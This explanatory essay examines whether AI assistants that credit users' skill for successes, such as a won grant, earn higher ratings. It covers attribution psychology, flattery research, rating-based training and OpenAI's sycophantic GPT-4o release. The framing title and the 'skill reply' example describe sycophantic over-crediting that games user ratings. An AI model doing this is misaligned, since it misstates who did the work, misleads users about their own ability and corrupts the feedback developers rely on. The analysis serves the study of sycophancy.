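# Exploiting self-serving attribution bias to raise AI assistant ratings

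## What it means for an assistant to credit the user

When people succeed at something with an AI assistant's help, the assistant can tell them who was responsible. People tend to credit their successes to themselves, so an assistant that agrees with them, whatever it contributed, may easily please them and earn higher ratings. Developers use ratings to train their models and to decide which versions to release, so a model could develop a habit of crediting the user without any developer intending it.

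Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with a grant application. The assistant proposes the central argument and rewrites two of the sections. The user supplies the facts about the project, edits the text and sends it off. Some months later the funder awards the grant, and the user comes back to say so. The assistant could answer in any of these ways:

- Skill reply: "Congratulations on the grant. It came down to your skill."
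- Assistant reply: "Congratulations on the grant. It came down to my work on the draft."
- Luck reply: "Congratulations on the grant. It came down to luck."
- Division reply: "Congratulations on the grant. It came down to both of us: I proposed the argument and rewrote two sections, and you supplied the facts and edited the text."

An assistant credits the user when it says that a good outcome came from the user's skill, effort or judgement. This can be true. If the assistant had only corrected the spelling, for example, the skill reply would be fair. In the case described, it is over-crediting, because it gives the user a larger share of the credit than the record of the work supports. On a scale from 0 to 1, the skill reply puts the user's share at 1 and the assistant reply puts it at 0. The record doesn't support either figure or any other exact fraction, so the division reply lists contributions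 without giving percentages.

### Attribution and its four classic causes

In psychology, an attribution is a judgement about what caused an outcome. Fritz Heider, who began the study of attribution in the 1950s, separated internal causes, which lie within the person, from external causes, which lie in the environment. In 1971 Bernard Weiner and his colleagues added a second distinction, between lasting and temporary causes. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, gives the example of someone who rows across a lake. A lasting cause of their success could be that the lake is narrow, and a temporary one could be a helpful wind. Combining the two distinctions gives the four classic causes, filled in here for the grant.

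| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Ability: the user is good at writing applications | Effort: the user worked hard on this one |
| External | Task difficulty: the funder had money for most applicants | Luck: the draft happened to reach a sympathetic reviewer |

Weiner came to think these categories were too neat. Ability can grow with learning, some people are hardworking by nature, and a person may see luck as a lasting trait of hers. He also adopted a third property, controllability, which separates effort from aptitude because people can decide to try harder but can't decide to have more aptitude.

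*The Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation* (Weiner, 2014) has no separate category for an assistant's help, but it treats help from another person as an external cause, and an unstable one because the helper may not be there next time. People don't seem to think of helpers very readily when they explain success. Weiner collected ten lists of leading explanations for success in 1985, most of them from research on schoolwork and exams. Ability and effort dominated, and only two lists had other people or a teacher among the top four.

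The self-serving bias is the tendency to attribute one's successes to internal causes and one's failures to external ones. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the example of drivers who blame an accident on the weather or other drivers, but credit their own alertness for a narrow escape.

According to Weiner, success makes people happy whatever caused it, but their other feelings depend on the cause. A dollar found by luck brings surprise, a dollar earned by hard work brings pride, and a dollar from a friend in a time of need brings gratitude. The grant winner, who already has the money, would therefore be happy under all four replies. The skill reply would add pride, the luck reply surprise, and the division reply presumably some pride and some gratitude. The effect of the assistant reply is harder to predict, because Weiner holds that people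 feel grateful for help that was freely given and required some sacrifice from the helper, and it is not obvious that users see an assistant's work that way. In the early studies behind this account, people imagined or remembered a success with a particular cause. Hearing the cause from an assistant is different because the user may not believe it.

Language models, too, often attribute a stranger's success to internal causes. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) gave three models short descriptions of people who had succeeded or failed, and had them choose effort, ability, task difficulty or luck as the cause. Their score adds the probabilities a model assigns to effort and ability and subtracts those for difficulty and luck, so +1 means wholly internal and −1 wholly external. The models tended to attribute success to internal causes and failure to external ones, although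 the smallest model favoured external causes overall. The options did not include help from someone else, so the experiment cannot show how a model would divide credit between a user and itself.

### How users rate an assistant

The most visible rating is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath a reply. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, pressing either button lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, but does not combine it with the user's other conversations. If the user announces the grant award in a new conversation, the stored record may therefore contain the congratulations and the thumbs-up but none of the drafting that would show who did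 what.

Developers also ask users to choose between two replies. Google occasionally does this in AI Studio, a site where people try out its models, by showing two responses to the same prompt side by side. A grant winner who saw the skill reply next to the division reply would, in effect, be choosing between two explanations of their own success.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's chatbot, includes possible signals that need no rating button, such as whether a user continues the conversation, the tone of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. When the share of heart-shaped "Love" reactions on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who like a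 chatbot may simply react more warmly and also keep using it. Users gave the heart to only about one message in a thousand, often to close a conversation warmly, and a reply to good news about a grant would be a natural place for one.

A user's own words can also serve as a rating. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to find feedback in real conversations and sort it into five categories. Four cover problems, such as a user rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake. The fifth is positive feedback, which would presumably include a message such as "we got the grant, thank you." In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used such feedback for training. They extracted 186,000 instances from a collection of everyday conversations and used them to build a predictor of user approval, without asking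 anyone to compare two replies.

Most of these ratings can come within moments of the reply, and even a user who comes back the next day may not know yet whether the help was any good. A delayed rating comes after the user has seen how the help turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shopping assistant that wrongly tells a customer who wants an 8K television that a certain model has that resolution. The customer is satisfied when asked on the spot, but not when asked after the television arrives. Liang and colleagues simulated such outcomes and showed them to the evaluator before asking for a rating, which removes much of the reward for a pleasing falsehood.

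The grant example involves both delayed and immediate ratings. When the user returns with the news, a rating of the drafting help is delayed and reflects a real result. A rating of the congratulatory reply is immediate, because the user has yet to experience the effects of believing the skill reply, such as deciding to write the next application alone. A developer who waited for outcomes before collecting ratings would avoid rewarding bad drafts but could still reward a flattering account of a good one.

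### How ratings become training signals

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training process. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

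Users can't rate every practice response, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would rate a reply. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label for whether the user had given the reply a heart. The reward model estimates the chance that a new reply would receive a heart, and it can score as many practice responses as the developer likes. If people who had just announced a success gave more hearts to replies that credited them, a reward model could learn to score such replies higher. An assistant trained on those scores could then learn to credit users, even though no one had set that as a goal.

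Ratings also affect which model the public gets. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how much they use it. In April 2025, relying on user feedback failed in both training and pre-release testing. OpenAI had added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Trial users liked it, so OpenAI released it, then began to withdraw it three days later. The company judged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and that the new signals had weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier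 statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Credit and praise

Praising the user's work differs from crediting the user for the result. "This is a strong application" is a judgement of quality, which the user could check by showing the text to a colleague. "It came down to your skill" is a claim about what caused the result, and it can be false even if the application is strong. A user can also deserve credit for the result without deserving praise for the writing, as when a clumsy application succeeds because its author found a fund that hardly anyone else had noticed.

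Weiner borrows an illustration from Kant in which everyone at a meal may enjoy the food, but only the cook can be proud of it. The user in this case is like a guest who brought the ingredients and adjusted the seasoning. Praising the application is like saying the food is good, but giving the user all the credit is like telling that guest they cooked it.

A tester who looked only for inflated praise, for example by checking whether the assistant calls weak work strong, would miss this. The skill reply would pass that check because the application was good enough to win and the reply does not mention its quality.

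A claim about why something succeeded also implies whether it will succeed again, which praise for a finished text does not. According to Weiner, people expect a success to recur when they attribute it to a stable cause. A user who believes their own skill won the grant has reason to expect another win, with or without the assistant, while one who believes the assistant's argument won it has reason to come back for help. People also consider the listener's feelings when choosing which causes to state. Someone declining an invitation is more likely to say they are ill than that the other person is boring, and Weiner reports that five-year-olds already understand why.

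### Why crediting the user is cheap

To give better help, the assistant would have to make a sounder argument or rewrite more carefully, and the funder might still say no. Crediting the user's skill takes one sentence after the work is over. The assistant can do this whether its help was good or poor, as long as the user succeeded somehow.

The user can seldom check it, either. Nobody knows how the panel would have scored an application the user wrote alone, so the assistant's effect on the award is mostly guesswork. It is easier to establish who contributed what, at least where the conversation survives, but people are not good at judging this unaided. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, describe a student much like the grant winner. The student types every word of an essay, but the AI proposed the thesis and restructured the main paragraphs. They built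 a tool, CoTrace, that traces each requirement in a piece of joint work back to the messages that introduced or prompted it. When they showed ten people the analysis of their own conversations, the participants' estimates of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale, a large correction, though in a small group.

The same study shows that a user could get most of the credit for a conversation or very little, depending on which work is counted. In 638 real conversations, users did 75–89% of the work of setting goals and requirements, while the models did 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. One remedy is to ask about each part separately. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, had participants rate their own and the AI's contributions to the core ideas, the structure and the wording, as well as overall. For the grant, that would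 credit the assistant with the central idea and a good part of the structure and wording. The facts, which the user brought, would need a separate category.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on accountability in work shared with AI, points out that even a complete trace cannot determine whether the AI's part should reduce a person's professional credit. An automatic rater may also judge the facts no better than the user does, since Han and colleagues found their reward model poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

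## Three views of how crediting the user affects ratings

An assistant can credit the user cheaply, and the user can seldom check the claim, but it doesn't follow that users will rate such replies higher. There are three views on this:

- **The flattery view:** People enjoy having a good opinion of themselves confirmed and like whoever confirms it, so crediting the user raises ratings.
- **The lost-credit view:** A rating is partly a judgement of how much the assistant helped, so any credit it gives the user comes out of its own. Obvious flattery also makes users suspicious.
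- **The fair-credit view:** Users often did the decisive part, so most such crediting is accurate and courteous. Only the false part is a fault.

The flattery view and the lost-credit view predict opposite effects on ratings. The fair-credit view is compatible with either, because it is about which replies are wrong, not which ones users like. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varies only whom a language-model assistant credits for a success, so the arguments rest mostly on research about people flattering other people.

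### The flattery view

The grant winner probably believes already that they wrote a good application. The skill reply reinforces that belief just after a funder has given them a reason to hold it. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, list several reasons why flattery works. It is pleasant to hear and raises self-esteem. People find it hard not to like someone who thinks highly of them, and they often feel they owe something in return for a compliment. A user can return the favour at once by pressing the thumbs-up button, whereas an employee who flatters their boss might have to wait months for something in return.

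According to JoVE, a science education publisher, effective flattery is specific, not excessive, and about something the person wants approval for but isn't fully confident in. Someone who won a grant with an argument that an assistant proposed may well wonder how much of the success was theirs. If so, the users who get the most undeserved credit from the skill reply could also be the ones who most want to hear it.

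*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from AI. In two experiments, 1,604 people considered a conflict with another person, either imagined or from their own lives. Those who received replies that took their side rated the replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These replies endorsed what someone had done in a quarrel and did not credit anyone with a success, so the result applies to the grant winner only by analogy. It is still a problem for the lost-credit view, because affirmation also raised ratings of quality.

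One reason for doubt is that the grant winner may not need much reassurance. Scientific American describes an experiment in which insincere flattery influenced people more if they had just written about a trait they wanted to change than if they had written about one they valued. Winning a grant is more like writing about a valued trait.

### Why the target of flattery believes it

The psychologist Edward Jones wrote an influential book on ingratiation, which means behaving in a certain way to be liked. Whether an act counts as ingratiation depends partly on its motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Roos Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam. This is ingratiation if you hope to borrow the friend's car and ordinary kindness if you don't.

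Vonk explains that when a flatterer depends on the target, as an employee depends on a boss, onlookers spot the ingratiation easily but the target is less suspicious. Jones thought that the two often take part in a kind of unspoken conspiracy, in which the target enjoys the compliment, the flatterer enjoys getting along with the target, and neither has much reason to examine the exchange more critically. The flatterer may not even realise that the compliment was insincere.

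Onlookers don't enjoy the compliment themselves, so they have no personal reason to believe it. This seems to affect ratings as well as opinions. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) combined the results of many studies and found that attempts to make a good impression raised interview ratings more when the person they were aimed at gave the rating than when an observer did.

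The same reply could therefore get different ratings from different people. A grant winner who presses thumbs-up after the skill reply is the person being complimented. A rater whom the developer pays to score the conversation is an onlooker, and would more easily notice that the assistant had proposed the argument. If the flattery view is right, it should be most accurate for users' own ratings.

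### When flattery backfires

Even the person receiving a compliment doesn't always believe it. *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities* (Fisher, 1981) summarises a 1973 review by Jones and Wortman that describes five ways the recipient might explain the compliment. The last column of the table applies these explanations to the skill reply.

| The target's explanation | Effect on the flatterer | What the grant winner might think |
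|---|---|---|
| The flatterer is manipulating me | The target thinks less of them than before | "It wants a good rating" |
| The flatterer says this to everyone | Little effect | "Chatbots always talk like that" |
| The occasion calls for it | Little effect | "That's what you say to someone who has won" |
| The flatterer is just being nice | The target may like them slightly more | "It's trying to be kind" |
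| The flatterer means it | The target likes them more | "It saw how well I handled this" |

Two of the five explanations lead to almost no change in ratings, and they seem especially likely with an assistant. A user who has seen a chatbot call every question excellent has good reason to treat "it came down to your skill" as a verbal habit. Crediting the user might then not affect ratings, which neither the flattery view nor the lost-credit view predicts.

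Jones and Wortman recommend that compliments be specific and discerning. "Your account of the pilot project is what convinced them" would sound more considered than the skill reply and be harder to dismiss as habit, but it could be just as false. If crediting the user does raise ratings, specific claims may raise them most, and those are harder to recognise as flattery.

Suspicion also depends on what the flatterer stands to gain. Jones found that targets are more likely to see through a compliment when the flatterer depends on them more. *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016) describes a related problem, the ingratiator's dilemma: people of high status are the most attractive targets but tend to be the hardest to win over. An assistant has no promotion to win, which may make its compliments seem disinterested. But its developer wants good ratings and paying customers, and a reply that ended by asking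 for a thumbs-up would remind the user of that.

### The lost-credit view

A rating is supposed to record how well an assistant helped the user get something done. If the grant was mainly due to the user's skill, the assistant can't have helped very much. Bendapudi and Leone (2003) made this argument about companies in *Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production*. They reasoned that when customers help to make a product that turns out better than expected, they will take much of the credit, give the company less, and so be less satisfied with the company. An assistant that gave the skill reply would encourage the user to take credit in the same way.

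The loss could continue after the rating if users who credit their own skill come back less often or stop paying. A developer who tracked return visits might see this loss even if the reply crediting the user's skill had earned a thumbs-up.

Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2019), in *Thanking, apologizing, bragging, and blaming*, propose that all four kinds of message involve a trade-off between appearing competent and appearing warm. People who say thank you seem warmer but less competent, because they have admitted to needing help, and bragging has the opposite effect. The skill reply also moves credit from the speaker to the listener, so the same trade-off may apply, although here the speaker gave the help rather than received it. If it does apply, the reply would make the assistant seem less competent, and competence is presumably what a user wants most from an assistant.

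Over-crediting may also look like a mistake. Fisher notes that people don't always like someone who likes them for qualities they lack, and may begin to doubt that person's intelligence or motives. A grant winner who clearly remembers asking for a new central argument might conclude from the skill reply that the assistant had lost track of the work.

The lost-credit view is weakest in its assumption about what ratings measure. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities of AI replies mattered to them and then rated replies from 21 models. On average, they gave helpfulness the highest importance, at 89.6 out of 100, just ahead of factuality at 88.7. But among replies to the same prompt, features the survey hadn't mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to ratings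 as textual measures of the seven qualities. So people can sincerely value helpfulness most and still give higher ratings for other reasons. They may also judge a reply more helpful because it was pleasant to read, as seems to have happened in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### The fair-credit view

The grant winner found the fund, knew the project, decided which of the assistant's suggestions to keep and risked rejection. Another assistant might have produced a similar draft, but only the winner could have supplied the facts about the project. Kim and colleagues' finding that users mostly set the goals and requirements themselves supports this view. If credit belongs mainly to the person who made the decisions, the skill reply exaggerates something true.

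The size of the exaggeration depends on what it means to cause a success. Suppose the application would have failed without the user's facts and would also have failed without the assistant's argument. Then "You couldn't have won this without your knowledge of the project" would be true, and so would the equivalent sentence about the assistant. The skill reply wrongly implies that nothing else mattered. A small change of wording would fix this, and the user might enjoy the corrected version just as much.

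Crediting the user can also be good manners. A friend who had edited the application would probably say "you earned it" and leave out the editing, and few people would call that a lie. Simmons (2019), in *Thanking and Apologizing*, an article about Chaudhry and Loewenstein's research, explains that thanks make the recipient look warmer and more competent, while bragging makes the listener look worse on both counts. An assistant that responded to good news by listing its own contributions would be accurate but might spoil the user's pleasure.

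Psychologists who study flattery generally define it by its motive. Rogers and colleagues count even accurate praise as flattery if the speaker offers it for personal gain. This definition is hard to apply to an assistant, because it is unclear whether a language model has motives of that kind. The fair-credit view avoids the problem because its only test is whether the reply matches the record. A developer who instead penalised every sentence that credited the user would train the model to be reluctant to credit people who had done nearly all the work.

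The comparison with a friend is limited because both friends know who did the editing, so the exaggeration misleads nobody. Users of an assistant are often unsure who contributed what, and some will take a reply that credits their skill literally. Even if most crediting is accurate, ratings won't necessarily discourage the rest, because users who can't tell earned from unearned credit may reward both.

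### A small model of the rating

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, can combine the flattery view with the lost-credit view. Nobody has measured its terms, and all the numbers here are invented.

rating = quality of help + a(1 − s) + b·s − suspicion

Here s is the share of credit the reply gives the user, from 0 to 1. Quality of help is the user's opinion of the work before reading the reply. The value of being seen as competent, a, is the number of points the assistant gains by taking all the credit. The value of being liked, b, is the number of points it gains by giving the user all the credit. Suspicion is the number of points it loses if the user finds the credit implausible.

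Rearranging the formula gives:

rating = quality of help + a + (b − a)s − suspicion

When there is no suspicion, giving the user more credit always raises the rating if b is larger than a, as in the flattery view, and lowers it if a is larger, as in the lost-credit view.

Suppose the quality of help is worth 5 points on a ten-point scale. With a = 1 and b = 3, the assistant reply, which gives the user no credit, scores 5 + 1 = 6, and the skill reply scores 5 + 3 = 8. Swapping the values of a and b swaps the two scores. If the user reads the division reply as an even split, it scores 7 in both cases. The luck reply doesn't fit the model because the model divides all the credit between the user and the assistant.

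Now suppose that users become suspicious when s exceeds the largest share of credit they find plausible, and that suspicion lowers the rating by half a point for every 0.1 above that share. The last two columns show this for a user who finds a share of up to 0.6 plausible and for one who accepts up to 0.9.

| User's share (s) | a = 3, b = 1, no suspicion | a = 1, b = 3, no suspicion | a = 1, b = 3, suspicion above 0.6 | a = 1, b = 3, suspicion above 0.9 |
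|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (assistant reply) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 (division reply) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 1 (skill reply) | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

When suspicion is included, the best reply gives the user exactly as much credit as they find plausible. For the user who finds credit plausible only up to 0.6, the skill reply does no better than the assistant reply. This result holds only if suspicion grows faster than liking. If suspicion lowered the rating by only a tenth of a point for each 0.1 of credit above 0.6, the skill reply would score 7.6 with that user and still be the best choice.

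Research on new employees gives some support for this shape. Wang, Liden, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Curvilinear Effect of Newcomer Ingratiation on Leader–Member Exchange*, found that ingratiation improved a newcomer's relationship with their supervisor up to a point and then harmed it. They argue that the more ingratiation supervisors see, the more they think the newcomer wants a good relationship, but as it becomes blatant they also increasingly suspect self-interest. The curve describes months of behaviour between people, so it doesn't show when a user would become suspicious of a single sentence.

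Whether b is larger than a may depend on how the developer asks for the rating. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined earlier studies and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. By analogy, b would count for more if the developer offers a heart-shaped reaction, and a would count for more if the developer asks whether the reply solved the problem. But even judgements about work can depend on liking. In a Chicago Booth article, Chaudhry says of how people choose teammates, "Often it just comes down to who's most likeable."

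The model also depends on users believing what the assistant says about its contribution. A user who has already decided who did what won't think the assistant less competent because it was modest. The a(1 − s) term then stays the same whatever the assistant says, so giving credit away doesn't lower the rating until the user becomes suspicious. This supports the flattery view, since people who have just succeeded may well have already decided who deserves the credit.

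The fair-credit view adds a comparison with the record. Suppose the record supports a share of 0.5 for the user. The highest-rated reply then over-credits the user by 0.1 in the third column of ratings and by 0.4 in the fourth. If users found plausible only what the record supported, the highest-rated reply would be accurate and ratings would do no harm. Where a is larger than b, the highest-rated reply errs in the other direction and gives the assistant all the credit. A more realistic model would also include suspicion of boasting.

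### Where the views disagree

Five questions divide the three views:

1. **How far do people take credit for success, and why?** A stronger self-serving bias raises the share that users find plausible, and so the amount of over-crediting that ratings could reward. If the bias is weak, the fair-credit view has less to worry about.
2. **Does the bias persist when the partner is a machine?** People might take more credit from an assistant because it has no feelings to hurt, or less because they don't see it as a rival.
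3. **Does an assistant gain or lose approval by giving credit away?** The flattery view and the lost-credit view disagree most directly here. The answer depends on the sizes of a and b and on when suspicion begins.
4. **Would training on ratings and outcomes teach a model to do it?** If the flattery view is right, training on ratings could teach a model to over-credit users. If the lost-credit view is right, it could teach the model to claim too much for itself.
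5. **How can a tester tell whether a model over-credits its users?** On the fair-credit view, counting how often a model credits the user is not enough, because the tester also has to know what the user did.

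## How far people take credit for success, and why

A user will probably find a reply plausible if it gives them about as much credit as they already give themselves. Psychologists have studied how much credit people take since the 1960s, usually by giving them a task, telling them they did well or badly, and asking them why.

### The standard experiment

In *Among friends?*, Campbell, Sedikides and colleagues (2000) used a version for two people. They tested 128 students in pairs in a laboratory, half with a friend and half with a stranger, and put the partners in separate rooms for what they called a creativity test. Each student spent five minutes listing uses for a brick, then five more listing uses for a candle. An experimenter emptied both partners' lists into one box and explained that the pair would get a single combined score.

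The researchers made up the scores, randomly assigning each pair of students a mark at the 93rd percentile (success) or the 31st (failure). Because the feedback had nothing to do with the work, the students told they had succeeded had on average done no better than the others, so any difference in how the two groups explained their results must come from the feedback. Each student then privately rated who was most responsible for the outcome and who made the greatest positive contribution, on a scale from 1 (the other participant) to 10 ("myself").

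Strangers averaged 6.25 after success and 4.99 after failure on a measure that combined the two questions. If two partners agree about who did what, their answers add up to 11, so accurate answers would average 5.5 across the group. Some students must therefore have overclaimed after success, though nobody can tell which ones.

On a scale from 0 to 1, 6.25 corresponds to a credit share of about 0.58. The conversion is rough because the students did not give percentages, but it suggests that people who succeed together with a stranger claim a little more than half of the credit. The skill reply puts the grant winner's share at 1, which is much higher.

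### How strong the bias is

To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers and call the result d. Among the strangers, the difference between success and failure was 1.26 points and the spread was about 1.5 points, so d was a little over 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large.

*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 503 such results from 266 studies and found an average d of 0.96. It defines the bias slightly more broadly than we have so far: the tendency to see the causes of good events as more internal, more lasting and more global (affecting many areas of a person's life) than those of bad events.

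Nearly every sample showed the bias, but its size varied widely. It was largest in children and older adults, much smaller in Asian samples than in American ones, and smallest in people with depression. The same reply could therefore seem fair to some users and absurd to others, and a reward model trained on their pooled ratings would learn something in between.

Studies of athletes test the bias on real successes and failures. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases in the competitive context*, Allen, Robson and colleagues (2019) combined 69 studies of 10,515 athletes and found an effect size of 0.62 for personal results. The true figure may be lower because they also found some publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

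Allen and colleagues also looked at how athletes divide responsibility within a team, which is closer to the grant winner's situation. Athletes claimed more personal responsibility for their team's successes than for its failures, but d was only 0.28, and the estimate comes from only four results.

The last column of the table converts each d into the percentage of people explaining a failure who would give a less internal explanation than the average person explaining a success. This assumes that answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. With no bias, the figure would be 50%.

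| Sample | Source | d | Less internal after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | Mezulis and colleagues | 0.96 | 83% |
| United States | Mezulis and colleagues | 1.05 | 85% |
| Other Western samples | Mezulis and colleagues | 0.70 | 76% |
| Asian samples | Mezulis and colleagues | 0.30 | 62% |
| People with anxiety | Mezulis and colleagues | 0.46 | 68% |
| People with depression | Mezulis and colleagues | 0.21 | 58% |
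| Athletes, personal results | Allen and colleagues | 0.62 | 73% |
| Athletes, own part in team results | Allen and colleagues | 0.28 | 61% |

Because d measures the gap between how people explain success and how they explain failure, a large d does not mean that they greatly exaggerate their part in a success. Someone who took exactly the right amount of credit for every success and blamed every failure on bad luck would have a very large gap. Among Campbell and colleagues' strangers, success and failure both contributed to the gap, with the average 0.75 points above the midpoint after success and 0.51 below it after failure. Only the result after success matters for an assistant that congratulates people.

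Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026) found the bias again, though not in everyone. In *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, 64 German students estimated things like the height of houses and the weight of animals. After each estimate, they saw how they supposedly compared with 350 others. In some categories, a computer program might have altered this feedback, and the students had to judge each time whether it had. According to *When success doesn't stick*, the researchers' own account of the study, the program appeared as an angel robot that could improve results or a devil robot that could worsen them. Students with higher self-esteem tended to accept good results as their own and blame the robot for bad ones, but students with lower self-esteem did not.

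When students in the same study thought the robot had altered a result, that result changed their expectations of their next performance only about half as much as it otherwise would have. So if the skill reply persuaded the grant winner that the award was their own doing, they would probably raise their opinion of their own ability more than if they credited the assistant.

### Expectation or self-esteem

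The obvious explanation for the bias is that people like to think well of themselves, but in 1975 the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued that it could arise without that motive. As Shepperd and colleagues describe the argument, people usually expect to succeed because they plan for success and work towards it. When they succeed, the result fits the plan, so they look no further for a cause. When they fail, they look for something that could have upset the plan, and they are unlikely to blame their own ability and effort, which were their reasons for expecting success.

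Effort also seems to rise and fall with success. Suppose someone improves an application after each rejection, but the funder keeps saying no. The application changed and the result didn't, so they could reasonably conclude that the problem lies with the funder. If a rewritten application wins, the rewriting looks like the cause. This person would show a self-serving bias, even though each conclusion is reasonable given the evidence.

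Some findings fit this account well. Several early studies found a stronger bias in men than in women, but they used tasks, such as darts, at which men expected to do better. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel, women showed the stronger bias. People who generally expect to do badly, including many with depression, show a weaker bias.

Supporters of the self-esteem explanation point out that the bias grows when more is at stake. In a 1976 experiment that Shepperd and colleagues cite, people gave more self-serving explanations when the experimenter described a test as well established rather than new and unproven. That description would change what the result implied about them, but there is no obvious reason it would change how well they expected to do.

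Campbell and Sedikides (1999) made the same argument on a larger scale in *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*. They took 14 factors varied in earlier experiments, including the importance of the task and the person's status and self-esteem, and identified which version of each posed the greater threat to a person's opinion of themselves. The bias was larger under the more threatening versions.

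This is good evidence for a motive, but not all 14 factors distinguish between the two explanations. One factor was how well people expected to do, and both explanations predict a larger bias in people who expect to do well. Such people have more to lose from failing and more reason to think that a failure needs a special explanation. The importance of the task is a better test.

People also feel threatened mostly by failure, and the grant winner has not failed. In *The Ego's Bodyguard*, Heine, Schmukle and Dufner (2025) gave 1,744 people a test of social sensitivity and randomly told them that they had done better than either 80% or 20% of others. A journal had accepted the study plan before they ran it, which reduces the risk of publication bias. Participants rated how valid the test seemed before taking it and again after getting their result. Bad news lowered these ratings by d = 0.89,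 while good news raised them by only d = 0.12. People seem to try much harder to explain away a failure than to endorse a success, perhaps because they roughly expected to succeed.

A winner who doubts how much of the success was theirs may still feel threatened, and the self-esteem explanation would then predict that they want to claim the credit more strongly.

### A test with moles

Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, tried to find out where in a person's thinking the bias arises. Participants had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole that popped up on a touchscreen. In some stretches of the game they scored if they hit close enough to the mole's centre, and in others scoring was random. They were never told which kind of stretch they were in, and after each hit they judged whether the result reflected skill or chance.

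The 51 players in the analysis were much more likely to answer "skill" after a good result. A small part of this was justified, because good results were slightly more common in the skill stretches (56% against 50%), but the rest was bias.

The researchers then built a mathematical model of how a player might reach a judgement. In the model, the player has a private idea of how close to the centre counts as close enough. If a hit that seemed good enough doesn't score, the player takes this as a sign that scoring is random. The player adds up such surprises from one hit to the next, gradually forgetting older ones. The bias could enter in two ways:

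- The player overestimates their aim, so too many hits seem good enough and too many misses look like bad luck.
- The player judges accurately whether a hit was good enough but reacts differently to good and bad results, for example by giving good results more weight.

The players' idea of "close enough" was on average almost twice as generous as the real limit, and they gave good results more weight than bad ones. To see which mattered more, Okamoto and colleagues removed each part of the model in turn and compared how well it still matched the players' answers, using AIC, a score on which lower is better. The full model scored 463.9. Making the weights equal raised the score to 483.3, and removing a general lean towards "skill" after good results raised it to 502.0. Giving the simulated players an accurate idea of the limit worsened the match most, raising the score to 525.5.

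This favours the expectation account, at least for quick physical tasks. A player who thinks they hit the mole well has good reason to suspect chance when the game records a miss. But the model can't explain why players overestimated their aim, which may come from a wish to think well of themselves.

Shepperd and colleagues similarly conclude that motive and expectation work together. For example, people set a lower standard of proof for conclusions they welcome. They tend to ask whether they *can* believe a welcome conclusion, and a modest amount of evidence is enough, but they ask whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one and look for reasons not to. The search for evidence feels objective to them in both cases.

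### Why the cause matters for ratings

If people take credit to feel good about themselves, the skill reply gives the grant winner something they want. If they take credit because they expected to succeed, the reply only repeats what they already believe. They might still rate it above the assistant reply because it agrees with them and so looks accurate, but it would give them no special pleasure.

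The two explanations predict different ratings for a reply that gives the user more credit than they claim. Suppose the winner privately puts their share at 0.6. On the self-esteem account, a reply that puts it at 0.8 could earn a higher rating than one that puts it at 0.6, if the winner can believe it. On the expectation account, 0.8 is a mistake, and the rating should fall as the reply moves away from 0.6 in either direction. In the formula from the previous section, the value of being liked, b, would be large in the first case and close to zero in the second.

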